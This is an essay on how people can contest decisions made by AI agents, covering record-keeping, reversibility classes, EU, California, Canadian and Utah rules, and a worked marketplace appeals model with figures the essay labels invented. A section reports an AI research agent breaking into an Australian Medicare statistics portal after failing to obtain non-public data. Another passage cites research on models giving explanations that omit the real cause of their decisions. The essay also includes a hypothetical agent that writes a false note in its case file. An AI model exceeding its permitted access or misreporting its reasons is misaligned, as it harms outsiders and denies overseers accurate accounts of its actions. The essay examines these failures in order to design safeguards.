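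Workday has a point, because a fault in one employer's settings would not show that its software discriminates everywhere. But if employers blame the software and the vendor blames employers, an applicant has nobody to appeal to. Pi and colleagues found that institutions' standard responses to people who contested AI systems included denying responsibility. The researchers advise people to work out early on which companies are involved. That is sensible advice for a campaign group, but it asks too much of somebody looking for a flat.

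The woman should be able to appeal to the property company, since that is the company she dealt with. The company would get the evidence from its supplier and, if none arrived by a deadline, would have to decide again without the score. This should apply even to a small landlord who cannot check a screening company's model, because he, unlike the applicant, can choose another supplier or write deadlines into the contract.

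This would still correct only one landlord's decision. If the screening company sent the same wrong score to 40 landlords, the woman would need 40 appeals. The screening company therefore needs its own duty to correct the score and tell everyone who received it. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, a lawsuit that tests whether US credit reporting law already applies to companies that score job applicants. If it does, applicants could dispute the data behind a score with the company that produced the score. Employers would also have to give applicants a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it, a protection borrowers don't have.

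### What the deployer has to keep

Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Without it, he might have had trouble proving what the answer was, because Air Canada had told him it would update the chatbot. A reviewer who tested the updated version would have got the right answer and might have concluded that Moffatt had misread his.

To check what an agent did, a reviewer needs:

- the instructions the deployer gave it, including any standing rules
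- the documents and data it read, as they were at the time
- every *tool call*, meaning each time it used another program to search, write, pay or sign something, and what came back
- its messages to and from other agents
- the exact version of the model and its settings
- any approval by a person, and what that person saw

In the example, the tool calls would show that the agent reported the woman for fraud before it had heard from her employer. A person could examine the saved payslip and judge whether it looked altered. With the model version on record, the deployer can run the old agent again on the same file. The deployer should do this several times, because agents do not always give the same answer twice. If the old agent refuses her in 19 of 20 runs, the fault is systematic and has probably affected other people. If it refuses her in eight of 20, the refusal was partly bad luck, and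 the deployer should not let such an unstable judgment decide anyone's case.

A deployer that uses a supplier's model may be unable to rerun it once the supplier retires that version. The deployer can ask the supplier to keep old versions available until the deadline for appeals has passed. Failing that, a dated log of changes would at least show whether the system being tested is the one that made the contested decision. Abiri recommends public change logs for a different reason, to let people see the rules that govern them. He also warns that when agencies automate decisions, they may keep records too thin for a court to review.

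Storage would cost little. If each decision produces ten megabytes of records, a million decisions fill ten terabytes, which costs a few hundred dollars a month at ordinary cloud prices. Privacy is a stronger objection to keeping the records, because they include former landlords' emails and other people's documents. Deployers can limit who may open the files and delete them after the appeal deadline, but some harm comes to light only after that.

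In the Workday dispute, applicants have no record of whether the company's AI features were used on them. To belong to the group suing over age, a person must show that those features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. Workday argues that there is no evidence of this for most of the 15,000 people. It also says that applicants describe the same rejections and silence from the nearly 500 employers that had not switched on any disputed feature as from the 112 that had. This is a strong argument against inferring anything from a rejection alone, but applicants could hardly have known which features an employer was using. If each rejection had included whether software scored the application, nobody would need to argue about it years later.

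### Why the agent's own explanation is not enough

The property company could ask its agent why it refused the woman. The agent would produce a clear and plausible answer, but it would write that answer after the event, from whatever was left in the file. If the company has since changed models, the explanation would come from a model that did not make the decision.

An explanation written at the time can also be wrong. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their explanations gave other reasons and almost never mentioned the pattern. Models have improved greatly since 2023, but an explanation can still leave out the factor that determined the decision.

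Notes that the agent makes as it works are more useful than an account it gives later, because a reviewer can compare them with the tool calls. If the agent wrote "employer confirms payslip is false" but never contacted the employer, the reviewer can see from the log that the note is false. The deployer can also test the stated reason by running the old version of the agent again without the payslip, as with the loan refused for "unstable income".

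### What people are entitled to see

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a significant decision on the output of a high-risk system, a category that includes most software for recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This makes the deployer answerable, but the article does not require it to reconsider the decision or to keep a record of an agent's tool calls for the person to see. Private renting is not on the list of high-risk uses, so the woman would probably have to argue that the screening score measured her creditworthiness.

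The 2026 amendment to the AI Act postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a separate chapter, so lawyers may argue that it already applies. But the right it grants depends on a system being high-risk, so it will be difficult to use before the rules for those systems take effect.

California's privacy regulations cover decisions about housing, lending, education, employment and healthcare. From 1 January 2027, a business that uses software to replace a person's judgment in such decisions must tell people beforehand, explain the software's role on request, and generally let them opt out. It does not have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. This gives businesses a reason to provide appeals, since an opt-out would force them to maintain a second, manual process. The rules have a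 similar weakness to Article 22 of the GDPR, because they do not apply if a person is sufficiently involved in the original decision.

California's legislature has also passed SB 947, which would ban employers from using AI alone to fire or discipline workers. Mills reported that the governor had until 30 September 2026 to sign it.

The Colorado rule, which takes effect on the same day as California's privacy rules, lets customers refused by a bank see the data its AI used. That data might be a page of figures for a scoring model, but for an agent it could include 40 web pages, a landlord's email and a score from another agent. The right to correct inaccuracies would be much more useful with an agent, but only if the bank saved what the agent read.

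### What can be undone

A good record and a willing reviewer cannot get the woman the flat. Some acts are easy to reverse, some can be reversed with effort or expense, and some cannot be reversed. Before an agent starts work, the deployer can sort its possible acts into these three groups and decide when a person should review each kind.

| | Examples | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Undoable | Hiding a listing, holding a payment for a day | Act at once, review if someone complains |
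| Undoable at a cost | Cancelling a booking, closing a shop's account | Give notice and wait before acting |
| Final | Letting the flat to someone else, sending private data to a stranger, deleting the only copy of a file | Get a person's approval first |

The same act can move from one class to another. The agent's fraud report could be undone only until the first landlord read it, because deleting the entry after that could not make him forget it. Software can sometimes delay this change, for example by keeping deleted files for 30 days or holding new fraud reports for a week while the person reported replies.

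Short delays can be worth more than long ones. Suppose the flat rents for $1,500 a month, so each empty day costs the company about $50. There is a 5% chance that the agent has wrongly refused the applicant who should have got it, and losing the flat would cost her $4,000 in temporary housing. If the company gives one day's notice before signing the lease and this catches 40% of such mistakes, it prevents $80 of expected harm for $50. If three days' notice would catch 60%, it prevents $120 for $150. The company should therefore wait one day rather than three, but it might not wait voluntarily, because it pays for the delay and the applicant gets the benefit.

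The agent should not decide which class an act belongs to, because it might misjudge the act in the same way it misjudged the case. The deployer can build the limits into the tools. A payment system could hold any transfer above $1,000 until a person approves it, whatever the agent writes in the request. The system also needs a limit on totals, since 5,000 wrong payments of $20 add up to $100,000 without any reaching the threshold.

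The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security agency, gives similar advice to organisations that use agents for cyber defence. According to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*, it recommends comprehensive logging, human approval for high-impact actions, and more autonomy only as confidence grows. The experiments with radiologists suggest that approval is a weak safeguard if the approver sees only the agent's summary. Before approving a final act, the approver should open at least one original document, such as the payslip.

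*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes shared systems that would make mistakes easier to trace and reverse. An *agent identifier* would let others find out which agent they are dealing with and who is responsible for it. A *rollback* would void or reverse an agent's actions, much as a bank can cancel a fraudulent card payment.

Rollbacks work best when both sides keep their accounts on the same system and nobody else has relied on the agent's action. Cancelling the new tenant's lease would fix the woman's case but harm someone who did nothing improper. Dishonest users could also abuse rollbacks, for instance by receiving goods their agent bought and then claiming the agent made a mistake. A neutral body would have to decide who gets a rollback, which means another appeal process. Where a rollback would hurt an innocent person, compensation is usually the better remedy.

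### Harm without notice: the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent harmed an outsider that had no idea the agent existed. The company had asked an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a portal for statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released to parliament:

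| Date | What happened | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team finds the incident while reviewing old runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw | 88 |

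The direct damage was small. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the data consisted of aggregated medical statistics and that no personal records were involved, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). He also said the system had not been compromised in any way. That seems inconsistent with OpenAI's email, which said the agent had found a way to make the server carry out its instructions, read parts of internal program files, and created a small test file. An agent with a different task could have done far more with that access.

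OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for both the unauthorised access and the company's response. Services Australia had received no decision it could appeal, so the share of wronged people informed, the first term in the correction rate, was zero for 83 days. That changed, and the apology followed, only because OpenAI found the incident through its own logs. This is a reason to keep records for longer than an appeal deadline would require.

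Requiring approval before final acts would not have prevented the breach, because the agent had no permission to break in and did not ask for it. Copying data is also a final act, since OpenAI could delete its copies but Services Australia would have to trust that it had. The better safeguard is to keep an agent under test away from systems it could damage. Agent identifiers would help with ordinary mistakes, because a website's owner could look up whom to contact. An agent that is breaking in may not show its identifier, although websites could refuse visitors without one.

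PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with a deadline. If companies had to report within 72 hours of finding an incident, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August, 26 days sooner than it did, but the 54 days before that would have been no shorter. A deadline that starts with discovery also gives companies a reason not to look for incidents, so they would also need a duty to monitor their agents while the agents run.

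In November the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that do not report incidents quickly. It also accepted a recommendation to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A company charged with such an offence could not defend itself by arguing that nobody there intended what the agent did. But fines go to the state, so they would not compensate a business or patient harmed by an agent.

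Penalties also work only against companies that a country can reach. Pi and colleagues note that the facial recognition company Clearview AI has no offices or assets in the EU and has not complied with European privacy fines. PM&C recommends encouraging AI companies to do research and training in Australia, partly to give the government more leverage over them.

The reports also need a single address with staff on call. OpenAI sent its email on a Thursday to a public tip-off inbox that staff checked once a day, and the prime minister's office did not hear about it for nine days. A single address with staff on call would have cost little and saved most of that time.

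## A worked example: appeals against an agent that makes a million adverse decisions a month

An invented online marketplace puts an AI agent in charge of disputes. The agent refuses refunds to buyers, freezes payouts to sellers and closes sellers' accounts. The figures are also invented, and start with those from the first example: a million adverse decisions a month, 5% of them wrong, a correction rate of 5.4%, and staff who can review 24,000 appeals in 4,000 hours. At $15 per ten-minute review, the staff cost $360,000 a month.

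| Illustrative figures | Refused refunds | Frozen payouts | Closed accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions a month | 900,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 45,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Harm if a mistake stands | $30 | $300 | $2,000 |
| Total harm | $1.35 million | $1.2 million | $2 million |

Closed accounts make up 2% of the mistakes but 44% of the harm. The correction rate counts a lost business and a lost $30 as one mistake each, so the marketplace also needs to track how much of the harm it prevents.

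### Adding one feature at a time

Each row of the next table includes the features of the rows above it. The costs cover staff, software, fees and losses to fraud, but not money the marketplace owed anyway.

| Illustrative figures | Correction rate | Harm prevented | Reviewer hours | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5.4% | 5.4% | 4,000 | $360,000 |
| Specific reasons and a one-step appeal | 6.5% | 6.5% | 4,000 | $360,000 |
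| Second look by a different model | 17.8% | 13.3% | 4,000 | $397,000 |
| Human review ranked by harm | 17.3% | 20.8% | 4,000 | $397,000 |
| A week's delay before closures | 16.6% | 28.0% | 4,000 | $587,000 |
| Monthly sample of unappealed decisions | 16.7% | 28.1% | 4,304 | $614,000 |
| Reopening cases that share a fault | 31.9% | 33.1% | 4,321 | $622,000 |
| External review with a default ruling | 32.2% | 38.0% | 4,321 | $665,000 |

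**Notice.** The marketplace sends specific reasons and a button that starts an appeal. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that the interface that explains a decision could also tell people what evidence would strengthen their case, provided it gives the real reasons and not ones designed to discourage appeals. Suppose 95% of wronged people now learn that they can appeal, and 40% of those do, while people who were not wronged appeal three times as often as before. The marketplace then receives 76,000 appeals, 19,000 of them from people who were wronged. Staff can still read only 24,000, so the correction rate hardly changes. Reading all 76,000 would raise it to 20.5% but take 12,667 hours.

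**Second look.** Another model reads every appeal about a refund or a payout. It can either grant the appeal or pass it to the staff. Assume that it repeats half of the agent's mistakes and catches 80% of the others, so it catches 40% overall. It also grants 1% of the appeals that should fail, which costs $29,000. Appeals about closures go straight to a person, because restoring a fraudster's account can be expensive.

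The second look works better if the model can request missing information. Du, Li and Huang (*Reviewing the Reviewer*, 2026) tested software on marketplace sellers' appeals that a first human reviewer had refused. Over four weeks, senior reviewers reinstated 48 of 136 sellers. These reversals often came from extra checks, such as whether an invoice was genuine, rather than from better reasoning about the same file. A language model alone agreed with the senior reviewers 70.8% of the time. Agreement rose to 87.5% when the model could request more information, and to 95.8% when it also had a structured record of past reversals. That test seems to have used only about 25 cases, but in live use the full system agreed with the reviewers in 132 of the 136. If such requests cut the share of errors in common from half to a quarter, the finished design would correct 37% of mistakes instead of 32%.

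**Ranking.** Staff now read every closure appeal, at half an hour each, and every remaining payout appeal. They spend the rest of their time on refund appeals drawn at random, which must take up at least a tenth of their hours. The correction rate falls slightly, because a closure appeal takes as long to read as three refund appeals, but the harm prevented rises by more than half. Judging a marketplace only on its correction rate would therefore give it a reason to neglect appeals from sellers it had put out of business.

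The marketplace could delay each closure by a week, warning the seller and holding payouts in the meantime. Suppose 70% of wronged sellers then appeal instead of 38%, because the warning reaches them while they are still using the account. Fraudsters also get another week. If the 19,000 properly closed accounts each do $10 of damage in that week, the delay adds $190,000 of harm and prevents $329,000. It stops being worthwhile once the damage reaches about $17 an account, so the marketplace should immediately close an account that sells fake medicine, for example.

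**Sampling.** Checking 1,825 unappealed decisions finds about 61 mistakes, which adds almost nothing to the correction rate. The check is useful for finding what the mistakes have in common.

**Reopening.** Suppose a courier has changed its tracking codes, and the agent now reads "returned to seller" as "never sent back". The agent relied on the code in 25,000 refusals, 10,000 of which were wrong. About 12 of the 61 mistakes in the sample have this cause, and the number of successful appeals that mention the courier also jumps. The marketplace corrects how the agent reads the code and has it decide the cases again at ten cents each, because having staff reread all 25,000 would cost $375,000, more than the $300,000 that buyers lost. If the new decisions fix 90% of the mistakes still standing, they correct another 7,625. Correcting how the agent reads the code also prevents about 10,000 mistakes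 the following month, which the table leaves out.

**External review.** Sellers who lose their appeal can go to an outside body, whose rulings bind the marketplace. The marketplace pays $100 a case and loses automatically if it cannot produce the record. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) supports this kind of rule, because it treats an explanation without access to the evidence as a separate way for an appeal to fail. If 140 wrongly closed sellers and 285 properly closed ones apply, and the body reinstates 80% of the wrongly closed sellers, it corrects 112 mistakes, which make up 0.2% of all the mistakes but 4.9% of the harm.

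The finished design costs $305,000 more a month than the starting point and prevents about $1.5 million more harm. The marketplace pays the extra cost, but its buyers and sellers get nearly all the benefit.

### Which feature matters most

Reopening shared faults adds the most to the correction rate, about 15 percentage points, but each change's measured effect depends partly on the order in which the changes are added. Better notice seemed to add only about one point because nobody had time to read the extra appeals. Removing better notice from the finished design would lower the correction rate from 32.2% to 23.6%. Removing the second look instead would lower it to 22.3%, and removing the reopening of shared faults would lower it to 16.9%.

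These results also depend on how many people appeal and whether mistakes share causes. If refund and payout appeals stayed at their original rates, 8,500 of the 11,800 corrections would come from reopening. If everyone appealed, about 19,600 corrections would come from the second look and about 5,400 from reopening. If every mistake had a different cause, reopening would correct nothing.

The error rate matters more for the cost. If the agent were wrong in only 0.5% of cases, the correction rate would stay much the same, but there would be a tenth as much harm to prevent. The week's delay would then cost $199,000 in extra fraud and prevent about $33,000 of harm. The delay covers its cost only when at least 3% of closures are wrong. At a 0.5% error rate, the second look would also grant nearly as many undeserved refunds as deserved ones, although at $30 each the marketplace could probably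 accept that.

### Canada: scrutiny by stakes

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to assess a system's impact before using it, publish the result, and update it when the system's functions change. The assessment places the system at one of four levels. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* bases the level partly on how long a decision's effects last and whether they can be reversed. Systems at levels 2 to 4 need peer review. Under the directive's 2024 text, software may decide alone at levels 1 and 2, but a person must make the final decision at levels 3 and 4.

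Safeguards do not lower a system's level, so a department cannot avoid its duties by promising a good appeal process. The directive also covers systems that only support a decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Adding a token human reviewer therefore doesn't take a system outside the rules, though it might under Article 22 of the GDPR.

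The marketplace's agent would be awkward to classify as a whole because closing an account is much more serious than refusing a refund, so it makes sense to assign a level to each kind of action. If closures were at level 3, staff would have to decide all 20,000, which would take 10,000 hours at half an hour each. Reading only the appeals takes 1,775 hours. If staff caught 60% of the mistakes they reviewed either way, deciding every closure would catch 600 mistakes instead of 420, because it would also cover sellers who never appeal. The extra 180 would cost about $4,100 each to catch, roughly twice the harm of a wrongful closure. The Canadian rule would make more sense for decisions that do greater harm, such as refusing someone a disability pension.

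### Utah: scrutiny by experience

Utah's pilot of AI acne prescriptions, run by the company Nolla Health, relaxes physician review in three stages, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). Two physicians must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. The AI then prescribes directly to up to 500 patients, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the last stage, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. To advance, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

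The agreement target is a reasonable test. If physicians would reject one in ten of the AI's prescriptions, the AI would have only about a 6% chance of passing on the first 100. The safety target is much weaker, because a serious reaction that affects one patient in 1,000 would probably not appear among the first 500. The scheme therefore needs the later reviews of side effects, even if the first stages go well.

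An earlier Utah pilot shows that an AI can stay at the first stage for a long time. In the pilot's first five months, Doctronic's AI recommended renewing a prescription in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. That agreement rate would have missed Nolla's target. In November 2026 a practitioner still had to authorise every request, and in April the state's medical licensing board had recommended suspending the programme (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*).

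The marketplace could use similar stages whenever it installs a new version of its agent, but with different numbers. The agent closes 500 accounts in about 18 hours, long before most appeals arrive. Utah avoids this problem by making the first two stages last at least four and eight weeks, respectively. The marketplace could do the same by giving the new version only 500 closures in its first month and leaving the rest to the old one. The 10% sample would also be impractical, because checking 100,000 of a million decisions would take 16,667 hours, and 1,825 checks are enough to measure the error rate.

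Utah's reviewers also sample the prescriptions the AI issues, so they could miss patients it wrongly turns away. A patient can message a physician at any time, but that again depends on the patient objecting. The marketplace must sample refusals because those are the harmful decisions.

### Fraudsters who appeal everything

Suppose all 19,000 properly closed sellers have software that appeals for them. Reviewing their appeals and those of the 700 wronged sellers would take 9,850 hours. Even if staff stopped all other work except the random draw, they could read only 37% of these appeals and would catch about 150 wrongful closures instead of 420.

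*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes limiting how much review capacity submissions can use and charging for any excess, without judging their content. The marketplace could make the first appeal free and take a $20 deposit for each further appeal from accounts that share bank details or a device. It would refund the deposit if the seller wins. On average, a fraudster with a 1% chance of recovering an account worth $500 would gain $5 from an appeal and lose $19.80 of the deposit, so would have no reason to appeal. An honest seller with a 60% chance of saving a $2,000 business would still appeal.

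The software could link the wrong accounts, as YouTube's did with Enderman's channel. The notice should therefore name the linked accounts, and a seller should be able to dispute the link without a deposit.

### A deployer that would rather pay

Paying without review is sometimes sensible. A quarter of the refund appeals are justified, so paying all of them wastes 75 cents of every dollar. On $12 refunds, that averages $9 per appeal, less than the $15 a review costs. The marketplace could pay such claims immediately until buyers notice and start filing false ones.

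Paying everyone who complains is a worse idea when the payments replace a repair. The courier fault costs buyers $300,000 a month, but only 38% of them appeal. If the marketplace settles this way, it spends $114,000 a month and keeps the other $186,000 for as long as the fault lasts. If these payments count as reversals, like other settlements, they can cause similar cases to be reopened. Once the marketplace has to repay everyone affected, it gains nothing by leaving the fault in place.

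The marketplace might also offer a wrongly banned seller $2,000 and keep the account closed. Some sellers would gladly accept, but $2,000 is an average, and a seller who has spent nine years finding customers could lose far more, so the seller should decide whether to accept. Without a rule against it, the marketplace could cap the payment in its terms of service. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) includes such a rule, barring Nolla from using its terms to limit its liability for harm its AI causes.

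### A fault that nobody affected can see

Suppose the agent starts treating sellers in one district too strictly, and freezes the payouts of 200 of the 10,000 sellers there each month instead of the usual 100. Each notice cites "an unusual sales pattern", which sounds plausible to a seller who has just had a good week. Few of them appeal, and nothing in their appeals shows that the district is the problem. The monthly sample has only about a one in five chance of including any of the extra 100 cases.

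The marketplace can find this fault by comparing districts. If freezes are independent, the monthly number would usually stay within about 20 of the normal 100, so chance is very unlikely to explain 200. The comparison does not prove a mistake, because a gang of fraudsters may have moved into the district. To test whether the address is the cause, the marketplace can rerun the agent on 1,000 of the district's files with a different address, which costs $100. If many of the freezes disappear, the address caused them.

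If they remain, the agent may be inferring the district from something else, such as the local courier. Staff would then have to pick some frozen accounts at random, call the sellers and check their sales against delivery records.
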